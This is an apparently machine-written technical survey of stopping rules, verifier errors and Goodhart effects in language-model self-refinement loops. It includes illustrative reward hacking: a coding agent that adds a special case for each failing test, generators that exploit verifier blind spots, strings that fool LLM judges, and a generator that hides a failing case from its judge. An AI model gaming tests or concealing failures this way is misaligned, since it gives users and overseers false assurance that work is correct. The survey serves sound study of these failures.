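# Proxy objectives and stopping rules in iterative self-refinement loops

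## How refinement loops work and how they decide to stop

In a refinement loop, a language model produces an output, something judges it, and the model revises it. These steps repeat until a rule ends the loop. The model's weights stay fixed, but the output changes, and usually so does the text the model reads before its next attempt. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) find this pattern in code generation with unit tests as a filter, in theorem proving with proof checkers, and in mathematical reasoning with trained models as judges.

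Suppose a user gives a coding agent twelve tests and a function that should sort invoices by date but crashes on some inputs. The agent edits the function and runs the tests, and two fail. The error messages go into the agent's context, and the agent edits the function again. The third version passes all twelve tests, so the loop ends and the user gets the code. The agent is the generator, which writes and revises the code. The test suite is the verifier, which checks each version. The error messages are the feedback, and "end when every test passes" is the stopping rule.

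Possible verifiers include human annotators, other language models, fixed rules, knowledge bases, compilers and the generator itself, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from reward signals. The literature also calls the verifier an evaluator or a reward model.

Whatever its form, the verifier is usually a substitute for a check that would take too much time or money to run every round. In the protein-design benchmark that Hegazy and colleagues use, ESMFold, a fast structure-prediction program, scores each candidate. The slower AlphaFold 3 supplies the label treated as correct, although it too is a prediction program and not a laboratory measurement. For the invoices, the fuller check might be to run the function on a year of real data and ask an accountant to review the result.

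### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 established the form of the loop that most later work discusses. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model for every step. Separate prompts have the model write a first draft, give specific and actionable feedback on it, and revise it. Each revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and feedback. A stop function takes the latest feedback and the round number, and ends the loop either at a set round or when the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a score. The experiments allowed at most four rounds and returned the last draft.

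The gains depended heavily on the task. In blind human comparisons of GPT-4's dialogue responses, the refined versions scored 74.6% and the unrefined ones 25.4%. On mathematical reasoning, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's inability to tell whether a solution contained an error, and report gains of more than five points when an outside source supplied that information.

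*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three components: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into a written lesson. The lessons go into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads on its next try. The loop runs until the evaluator judges the attempt correct. For programming tasks, the agent writes up to six unit tests and runs its code against them. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar benchmark.

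### The verifier's two jobs

A verifier guides each revision and determines when the loop stops. The test suite in the invoice example does both, which makes the two roles easy to confuse, but a verifier can be good at one and bad at the other. It might identify wrong outputs with perfect reliability but give no hint of what to change, or give excellent comments but approve too many wrong outputs.

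Shinn and colleagues tested their system with different components removed on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. The base model solved 60% of them and the full system 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the system also solved 60%, because the tests caught errors but the fixes were not based on them. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, fewer than the base model without a loop. The agent could not tell when a program was already right, so it went through every round and made harmful edits along the way. The sample is small, with eight percentage points representing four programs. The tests also guided the edits as well as determining when to stop, so removing them does not cleanly separate the two effects.

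In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) had models edit drawings written in TikZ, a LaTeX package for graphics, and asked human annotators to rate the results. One verifier always replied that the change had not been applied. With this verifier, the weaker generator, a Qwen model that started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings out of 100, still improved somewhat. The stronger one, Gemini 3 Flash, started with about 75 and got worse, since most of the drawings it was told to correct were already correct. Another verifier returned a score and no comments. With that one, Gemini reached as many as 85 perfect drawings, while Qwen gained only two. The score came from comparing each drawing with images that humans had already marked perfect, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, so 85 is closer to an upper limit than to a practical result. The results still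 support the paper's recommendation to measure the quality of a verifier's decisions separately from the quality of its feedback.

Incorrect feedback misdirects revision, and it caused most of the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined by hand. Feedback that put the error in the wrong location accounted for 33% of these failures, and feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix accounted for 61%. Only 6% came from a bad revision after good feedback. Feedback errors waste rounds, but a later round can repair them. In a third of the successful cases, the model succeeded despite partly incorrect feedback.

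Errors about when to end are harder to undo. A false acceptance, in which the verifier passes an output that is in fact wrong, hands the user a bad result, and there is no later round. This is what happened to Reflexion on MBPP. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. (These are shares of the accepted programs. A false-acceptance rate in the usual sense would be a share of the wrong ones.)

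A false rejection occurs when the verifier fails a correct output and sends it back for revision. Shinn and colleagues consider this less harmful than a false acceptance, because the agent may notice that the test is wrong and leave the code alone. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*. In their main example, the verifier rejects a valid plan, the repair step breaks it, and the verifier then accepts the broken version. In the worst repair trajectories they measured, a revision damaged a valid plan with a probability close to 0.94. Which error is worse therefore depends on what the generator does to correct output when told to revise it.

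### The main stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds, and Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, call it the most common in the literature. They ran three small commercial models for ten rounds each on 50 tasks where the goal was faster and leaner code. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. Because the number of rounds doesn't depend on the output, an easy task finished in round one still goes through the remaining rounds, which can make the result worse, and a hard task gets cut off before it is finished.

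A score threshold ends the loop once the output's score reaches a set level. Hammar and colleagues show that, if each round costs the same and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is to use the same threshold in every round. In their tests, this beat every fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models. Their loop also keeps the best version so far, so a bad revision cannot lower the score. The proof, however, assumes that the score equals the output's quality. When the two differ, the loop can stop too early or too late. In the TikZ study, the model-based judges' scores clustered near the maximum. The best threshold for the best judge was 0.98 out of 1, and human raters still found about 29% of the drawings that cleared it less than perfect.

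With a pass-or-fail verifier, the natural rule is to stop at the first acceptance, as the invoice agent does. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model repairs a program until it reproduces every state transition in a sample to within a billionth. Each round, the model receives only the current code and its current failures, with no memory of earlier rounds. The typical error is a false acceptance, which becomes more likely the longer the loop runs. If a verifier passes 5% of wrong outputs, the chance that it passes at least one of ten independent wrong attempts is about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, and as Hegazy and colleagues point out, a generator that adapts to earlier verdicts can find the verifier's weak spots, so a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries may be unreliable under repeated use.

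One remedy is to ask the judge several times and require a majority. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad output one time in five, a majority of three independent votes does so about one time in ten. But three calls to the same model on the same output may all miss the same error, in which case the second and third votes use more compute but add little. Wu and colleagues collect several votes on each plan in each round and convert the count into a probability that the plan is valid, rather than taking the majority. They assume independence in their model but acknowledge that repeated queries may be correlated.

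A loop can also end when the generator declares that it is done. Self-Refine permits this, and its mathematics results show the usual error of approving too readily. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Reflexion's self-written tests depend less on the generator's judgment because the code is actually run, but a generator that has misread the task may write tests with the same misreading. Who decides that the work is done also matters for goal commands in coding tools, which keep an agent working until a stated condition holds.

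Other rules stop the loop when little changes between rounds. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists convergence in output quality as one of Self-Refine's possible stopping conditions. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) traces the idea to model training, where engineers stop once validation performance has not improved for a set period, and cites a recent method that ends multi-agent refinement when successive outputs stabilise. But an output can be stable and wrong. In the TikZ study, many revisions only reformatted the code, added comments or shifted the whole picture, so a rule based on stability would have treated the refinement as successful even though the requested edit was still missing.

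Finally, nearly every loop has a budget that ends it when no other rule has. The program-repair loop in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* allows five rounds by default, and in one set of experiments Reflexion stopped trying a question after three consecutive failures. A loop can run out of budget whether or not its output is good, so it is a mistake to treat the result as finished work. The choice of which version to return also matters when the final round makes the draft worse, because Self-Refine returns the last draft while Hammar's loop returns the best-scoring one.

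### Proxy objectives, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

All of these rules except the fixed count and the budget act on something measurable in place of what the user wants. The intended objective is what the user wants from the output, whether or not anything in the loop measures it. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that the loop pursues instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true value of an output y to a request x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy score. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

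Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

For the invoice function, r̃ could be the share of the twelve tests that pass, and r\* could be how well the function handles the invoices the company will receive. A function that sorts correctly and one that looks up the twelve expected answers get the same r̃.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, test results are a decent guide to the quality of code written without looking at the tests, but a poorer one once an agent has revised the code six times solely to pass them. Reward hacking is the corresponding behaviour of raising the proxy score without improving the intended objective, or while harming it. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one Wang and colleagues take from earlier work, which requires expected performance under the true objective to fall.

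Wang and colleagues write about training, where pressure on the proxy works through weight updates. A refinement loop does not update weights, but pressure still reaches the output by two routes. Feedback in the context shows the generator what the verifier rejected, and sometimes the exact value needed to pass. The stopping rule then selects outputs that pass, including those that pass by luck. Neither route requires an intention to cheat. Results from training do not establish how strong the pressure becomes over five or ten rounds, compared with thousands of training steps, so that has to be measured.

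### Three failures that look alike

When a refinement loop ends with a poor result, the user sees only that result, which could have happened for at least three different reasons.

A loop may stop too early, while its output is still faulty. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a controlled case in which a system generates safety-critical software and three formal verification tools check it. When the researchers recorded the tools' verdicts but withheld them from the loop, all 15 runs stopped on software that failed at least one tool. When the loop received the verdicts, all 15 runs reached a version that passed. In eight of the 15 runs that stopped early, the software failed only one of the three tools, so a loop without that tool would have reported the software as verified.

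A loop may also keep revising output that is already good. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes and then revises the box. Across 505 samples, boxes that were already good at first mostly got worse with further steps. Even picking the best step for every image would have helped only on the hard cases, where it would have replaced failures with slightly milder ones.

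The remaining possibility is that the loop drifts towards what the verifier rewards. The invoice agent adds a special case for each failing test, so more tests pass but the function gets no better at sorting invoices. Wu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the acceptance rate keeps rising after the share of truly valid plans has peaked.

Telling these failures apart requires a held-out check, a test that is hidden from the generator and does not control the loop, run on the output of every round. If held-out quality was still rising when the verifier accepted the output, the loop stopped early. If it peaked and then fell, the loop ran too long, and drift was involved if the verifier's own score kept rising during the fall. Extra rounds may improve the output of a loop that stopped early, but they will usually make the other two failures worse.

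### What each kind of evidence can measure

Theory can identify the best stopping rule for given error rates and costs, and the conditions under which a guarantee holds, but it cannot provide the error rates. The single-threshold result of Hammar and colleagues requires two regularities in their fitted data to hold exactly. The guarantee of Hegazy and colleagues requires a log of correctly labeled earlier runs from the same distribution as the new run.

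Experiments that measure quality separately from the score can show, round by round, how the two diverge, but they take a lot of work. The TikZ study needed eight annotators and thousands of ratings to cover two generators over five rounds, and it can't show what happens in loops that run for fifty rounds.

Benchmarks with hidden tests cover many more tasks and models, but they usually score only the final output, where early stopping and drift can produce the same score. The hidden tests are also a proxy, though the generator has had less chance to fit them. Observing tools in use shows which stopping rules people actually rely on, what evidence a verifier is given, and when sessions end. It can't show what share of sessions ended at the right point unless someone independently checks the work afterwards.

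## What theory says about stopping when an imperfect verifier approves

In the easiest loop to analyse, which statisticians call rejection sampling, nothing carries over between rounds. The generator writes an answer, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator starts again from the same prompt. The loop returns the first answer the verifier accepts.

Let q be the probability that a fresh attempt is right. Let r0 be the false-acceptance rate, as a share of wrong attempts, and r1 the false-rejection rate, as a share of right ones. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability q(1 − r1), and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − q)r0. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

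q(1 − r1) / (q(1 − r1) + (1 − q)r0)

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same expression from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the verifier errs 5% of the time in each direction, so r0 = r1 = 0.05. If the generator gets a task right half the time, the formula gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or a 95% chance that an approved answer is right. If the generator gets the task right one time in fifty, the chance is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%. The verifier's error rates haven't changed, but 49 of every 50 attempts at the harder task are wrong, and the 5% of those that the verifier approves outnumber the right answers it approves.

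The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − r1) / r0, which is 19 here. Even odds become 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 19 to 49.

The same arithmetic affects any search for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies tools that flag invented citations and calculates their precision when about 2% of citations are invented. For the best tools, one in every six to ten flags is correct. For the most aggressive, fewer than one in 35 are correct, even though these tools detect at least 87% of the invented citations.

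### Why a larger budget does not raise the figure

Running the loop for longer does not change the 28%. Every attempt has the same q and the verifier's error rates stay the same, so an acceptance in round 40 is as likely to be right as one in round 1. A larger budget only makes it more likely that the loop accepts an attempt at all.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending with a right answer. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted, then N attempts succeed with probability

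S(N) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

For the hard task, a = 0.019 and s = 0.068. Ten attempts produce a right answer 14% of the time, fifty attempts 27%, and no number of attempts more than 28%. (Iyengar's system draws all N answers and picks at random among the accepted ones, which succeeds exactly as often as taking the first.)

Only a larger ratio (1 − r1) / r0 raises this ceiling. A common one-number summary of a verifier is its discrimination, J = 1 − r0 − r1. When J is zero, right and wrong answers pass equally often, and an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than any other. Above zero, though, a higher J does not guarantee a more accurate first acceptance:

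| Verifier | r0 | r1 | J | Right at first acceptance, q = 0.5 | Right at first acceptance, q = 0.02 | Average attempts, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 95% | 28% | 15 |
| Stricter, invented | 1% | 40% | 0.59 | 98% | 55% | 46 |
| LLM verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 71% | 5% | 3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 97% | 38% | 31 |

The error rates in the last two rows come from *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise in training, and the other figures follow from the formula. Researchers measured the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, using wrong answers made by corrupting right ones. Natural mistakes may be harder to catch. The calculation assumes that a verifier errs as often on hard tasks as on easy ones, but Iyengar finds that the accuracy of model judges varies with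 task difficulty.

The hypothetical strict verifier rejects 40% of correct answers but still does better than the worked example, because rejecting a correct answer only means that more attempts are needed. This holds only if each attempt starts from scratch, since revising a rejected correct answer can make it wrong.

With a scoring verifier, raising the acceptance threshold lowers r0 and raises r1. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at each threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a single question, the accuracy of rejection sampling depends only on q and this curve. Extra compute can therefore improve accuracy if it makes a stricter threshold feasible. The gain usually has a limit, which depends on the slope of the curve at its strictest end. If right answers are m times as likely to pass there as wrong ones, accuracy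 approaches mq / (mq + 1 − q). Accuracy reaches 100% only if the verifier can accept some right answers while accepting no wrong ones.

Best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the highest-scoring one, approaches the same limit but generally needs more compute.

Accuracy at low compute is not enough to predict the limit that accuracy approaches as compute grows. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two verifiers gave the same accuracy at low compute and very different accuracy at high compute. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even if the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy that is still rising at the current budget may rise no further or may eventually reach 100%. This is because accuracy at low compute depends on lenient thresholds, while the limit depends on how the verifier treats the few answers it scores highest.

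### Hard tasks stay in the loop longest

Over a batch of tasks, later acceptances are less reliable because hard tasks make up a growing share of those still open, even though the accuracy for each task is constant. In a batch where half the tasks have q = 0.5 and half have q = 0.02, with the 5% verifier from before, 87% of the acceptances in round 1 are right. By round 6, only 3% of the easy tasks are still open, compared with 70% of the hard ones, and just 44% of that round's acceptances are right.

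Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval as the verifier and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ to measure correctness. They found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. Most easy tasks ended within a few attempts, and on the remaining tasks the models were more likely to produce a wrong program that passed the ordinary tests.

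They then penalized mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that was accepted lost up to eight, and returning nothing earned zero. With a penalty of four, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though compute was not penalized. At that penalty, an accepted program is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. In the imagined batch, the share of accepted programs that are correct is 87% in round 1, 81% in round 2 and 73% in round 3. The loop should therefore stop after two attempts and return nothing if neither is accepted, and with a large enough penalty it should make no attempts at all.

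The same ceiling limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one. If a single attempt by the strong model is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers, no number of attempts by the weak model will close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produced more false acceptances. A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of this effect. False acceptances rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why.

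Forecasts based on average accuracy are also too optimistic when problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### One wrong answer, many verdicts

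A generator may also keep the same answer and change only the wording. Suppose the answer is wrong, the judge has a 5% chance of accepting it in each round (r0 = 0.05), and the judge's errors are independent from round to round. The chance that the judge rejects it 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A loop that stops at the first acceptance therefore has about a 64% chance of accepting the wrong answer within 20 rounds.

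Since real judges' errors are correlated, Iyengar models each answer as having its own propensity to pass. At one extreme, every verdict is independent, and 20 rewordings of an answer have a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. At the other, the judge always repeats its first verdict on an answer, so 20 rewordings have the same 5% chance as one. Real judges fall between these extremes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight LLM judges.

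Correlated errors thus make repeated submission less dangerous, but they can also cause a majority vote to lower precision. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer with probability 95%, a deceptive third of wrong answers with probability 80%, and the other wrong answers with probability 5%. A single verdict accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. A majority over very many verdicts accepts all of the deceptive third and none of the others, so false acceptances grow by 11%, while true acceptances grow by only 5%. Iyengar proves that, with many candidate answers, precision falls exactly when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

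A deterministic test suite gives the same program the same result on every run, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. A false-acceptance rate of 5% means that the same 5% of wrong programs in some sample pass every time. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that checks at finitely many points can falsify a claim but cannot certify it. In its run of 20 mathematical problems, all three false passes happened because the points checked did not include the decisive one.

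Such gaps are systematic, and a generator can search for them, as the invoice agent does when it adds a special case for each failing test. The 5% measured on fresh programs does not apply to programs that an agent has revised to pass the tests.

Model judges make systematic errors as well as random ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock openings, such as phrases that introduce a line of reasoning, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. Strings found by deliberate search raised the rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions had a smaller effect, with rates of at most 58% on Llama-based judges. An ordinary refinement loop may never produce these attacks, but they show how far r0 can move once the answers are no longer a random sample.

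### Graded scores and the four variants of Goodhart's law

A loop may also select by score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways selecting for a high score can go wrong.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Each score combines an output's quality with some error, so the highest-scoring outputs tend to be both good and overrated. If a judge rates eight versions of the invoice function, the winner's score is probably a little too high.

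In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and quality changes at extreme values. A few comments make code easier to read, and a judge may have learned to reward them, but a function with 400 lines of comments is outside the range in which that relation held.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the loop changes something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful programmers write thorough documentation, so documentation predicts working code, but adding documentation to the invoice function does not fix the sorting.

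Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goal, learns what the measure rewards, and supplies it. For example, a generator that aims for approval might hide a failing case from the judge.

In the regressional case, let quality V and error X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let the proxy be U = V + X. About 8% of outputs have a proxy score of 2 or more. These outputs average about 2.64 on the proxy and 1.32 in quality. Because quality and error have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of any given proxy score.

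Raising the threshold to 4 leaves about one output in 430, with an average proxy score of 4.42 and an average quality of 2.21. The score now overstates quality by an average of 2.21, up from 1.32. But average quality has also risen, and in this model it keeps rising with the threshold. A user who wants the best output should still set the threshold as high as the budget allows, then adjust the score downward to estimate quality.

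### Error with heavy tails

That conclusion depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose one output in a thousand contains something that makes the judge overrate it by ten points, whatever its quality, and everything else stays the same. At a threshold of 2, the average quality of accepted outputs is 1.30, almost as before. At a threshold of 8, average quality drops to 0.11, because ordinary outputs almost never score that high and nearly every accepted output has the ten-point error. At a threshold of 14, average quality rises to 2.2, because an output now needs both the error and real quality to pass.

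A verifier's error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a rule that accepts every output scoring above a threshold t. It proves that the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the average of all outputs as t grows if the error is independent of quality, meets a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. Very high scores are then almost always due to one enormous error. If the error instead has sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of accepted outputs rises without limit as t grows.

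"Catastrophic" here means that average quality falls back to that of a random output, which wastes the effort of selection but leaves the user no worse off than without it. When the verifier's error is independent of quality, a threshold can never push average quality below that level. A loop can do worse only if the error depends on quality, as when a trick raises the judge's score but breaks the code.

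To see which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling 7B-alpha's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. The researchers think real reward models violate the independence assumption, and they warn that weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often are not.

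Dependence can spoil selection even when all tails are light. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let the scores of right answers follow one normal distribution and those of wrong answers another. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n at first becomes more accurate as n grows. Later the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls towards zero. With means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for right and wrong answers, the two maxima draw level at roughly

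n\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n\*, which is an approximation and not the exact best n, is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n\* is almost 3,000. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a judge fails within a normal budget or so far beyond it that nobody would notice.

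### When a proxy is unhackable

The narrow definition of reward hacking that Wang and colleagues cite comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022), which also defines the opposite, an unhackable proxy. A proxy is unhackable relative to a set of policies (ways of choosing actions) if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward.

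This condition is harder to meet than ranking individual outputs correctly. Suppose a flawless invoice function is worth 2, a partly working one 1 and a broken one 0, and the tests score them 2, 1.9 and 0, which is the right order. One agent always writes the partly working version, while a second writes the flawless version 60% of the time and the broken version otherwise. The second agent's output is worth more on average, 1.2 against 1, but the first agent's average test score is higher, 1.9 against 1.2.

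Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, and a frozen model with a few prompts may reach only a small set, but checking a proxy would require knowing the true reward of those policies. The definition also doesn't cover how much true reward is lost, or whether a loop would find a policy that scores higher on the proxy but is actually worse within ten rounds. A proxy can count as unhackable even if its score rises while true quality stays the same, which is already a failure for a user waiting on a result.

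### The curve with a peak

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection can go before it hurts. One reward model, the "gold" model, took the place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, selected outputs with the proxies, and let the gold model score the selected outputs. For best-of-n the gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

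R(d) = d(c1 − c2·d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator ordinarily writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c1 is the initial gain per unit of distance, and c2 sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The total gain peaks at d = c1/(2·c2) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

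For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert distance into a number of samples. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about 150 samples, and the point where the gain disappears, d = 4, corresponds to about 24 million. Because distance grows so slowly with n, drawing two or three times as many samples as the peak requires would reduce the gain only slightly in this example.

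The curve is an empirical fit to models of the GPT-3 generation, with a reward model's scores treated as true quality, so we can't use its constants to draw conclusions about a current coding agent and its tests. Reinforcement learning on the same proxies required a different formula, and there is no reason to expect rounds of revision with feedback to follow either one.

The claim that quality peaks only once has a firmer basis. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof covers selection from a fixed distribution of outputs, so it does not apply to a loop whose feedback changes what the generator writes next.

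### Remedies and what they require

If quality has one peak, the obvious remedy is to stop there. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds that peak for best-of-n and two related procedures. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n − 1), so the method can compute expected true quality for every n and solve for the point where another sample stops helping.

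Suppose outputs are ranked by the judge's score, and quality equals the percentile for the lower 95%, but the top 5% are worthless outputs that fool the judge. A single draw then has an expected quality of 0.45. Taking the best of four raises this to 0.62, the maximum, but the best of twenty has an expected quality of only 0.32, which is worse than a single draw. The calculation is easy if the quality at each percentile is known. HedgeTune requires a one-time calibration on a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and the sample must include enough top-scoring outputs to show where the proxy fails.

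A milder measure is to choose among the candidates at random, with higher scores more likely to win. Khalaf and colleagues tested this in an artificial setup where the proxy was inaccurate only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With the randomness well tuned, expected quality was about 10% higher than under plain best-of-n with roughly 50 or more samples. Results were weaker in a robot-control test with 75 candidates on 60 cases, reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

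Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stop sampling near the resulting n\*. This avoids the need for labelled data but assumes that the two groups correspond to right and wrong answers. If the judge gives its highest scores to a common type of wrong answer, the method will treat those answers as right.

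In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for stopping training that guarantees the true reward won't fall, given a limit on how far the proxy differs from it. They represent each policy as a point in space and each reward as a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point at most 30 degrees apart, any step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction still increases the true reward. Early steps follow the proxy's direction almost exactly. Later steps turn away from it as training reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, and the rule stops training before a step exceeds the 60-degree limit.

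The rule needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, while a cautious bound stops training when the true reward could still rise. Nobody has such a bound for a test suite and a user's wishes, and a refinement loop does not take small geometric steps. The idea of stopping when further proxy gains become hard to get still applies, because the proxy and the intended objective are most likely to diverge at that point.

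For fresh attempts with an accept-or-reject verifier, the unknowns are q, r0 and r1, and how they vary between tasks. Iyengar estimates them from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 labelled samples per task, and uses them to choose the models, the number of samples, and the number of verifier calls or the acceptance threshold. On tasks outside the pilot, these choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The choices can be good even when the forecasts behind them are quite inaccurate, because an error that affects all options equally does not change their order. But the method assumes that attempts at a given task are independent, and in a refinement loop each attempt starts from the answer the verifier has just rejected.

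## Repeated repair of one answer: a model and its tests

Revising an existing answer carries a risk that starting afresh does not, because a revision can ruin an answer that was already right. Wu and colleagues build this risk into a simple model. At any moment the current answer is either right or wrong. A repair fixes a wrong answer with probability α and breaks a right one with probability β. If Q(t) is the share of answers that are right after t rounds, and every answer goes through repair in every round, then

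Q(t + 1) = Q(t)(1 − β) + (1 − Q(t))α

The first term counts the right answers that survive the repair, and the second counts the wrong answers that it fixes.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a repair is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Yet if 90% of the answers are right at the start, one round lowers the share to 84%, a second lowers it to 80.4%, and further rounds take it down towards 75%. The share falls because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one at the start, so the repairs break more answers than they fix. If only 40% of the answers are right at the start, the same repairs raise the share to 54%, then to 62.4%, and further rounds take it up towards 75%.

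Gains and losses cancel at the fixed point, Q\* = α/(α + β). Subtracting Q\* from both sides of the equation gives

Q(t + 1) − Q\* = (1 − α − β)(Q(t) − Q\*)

The distance from the fixed point therefore shrinks by the same factor every round, 0.6 in this example. As long as α + β is below 1 and the rates stay constant, quality moves in only one direction. If quality rises and then falls, the repair rates must have changed between rounds.

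The equation describes forced repair, but most loops revise only what the verifier rejects. With false-acceptance rate r0 and false-rejection rate r1, the change in Q over one round is then

(1 − Q)(1 − r0)α − Q·r1·β

A verifier that rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones turns the six-point loss in the first example into a gain of 2.4 points. Most right answers never reach the repair step, so β applies to very few of them.

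### When one more repair is worth it

The loop does not know whether a particular answer is right. Let b be the probability that it is, given the verdicts so far. One more repair changes that probability by

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

which is positive when b is below α/(α + β). The rule is to repair while b is below the fixed point and to return the answer once b reaches it. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the loop should return an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. One in five such answers is wrong, but a repair would lower the chance to 78%.

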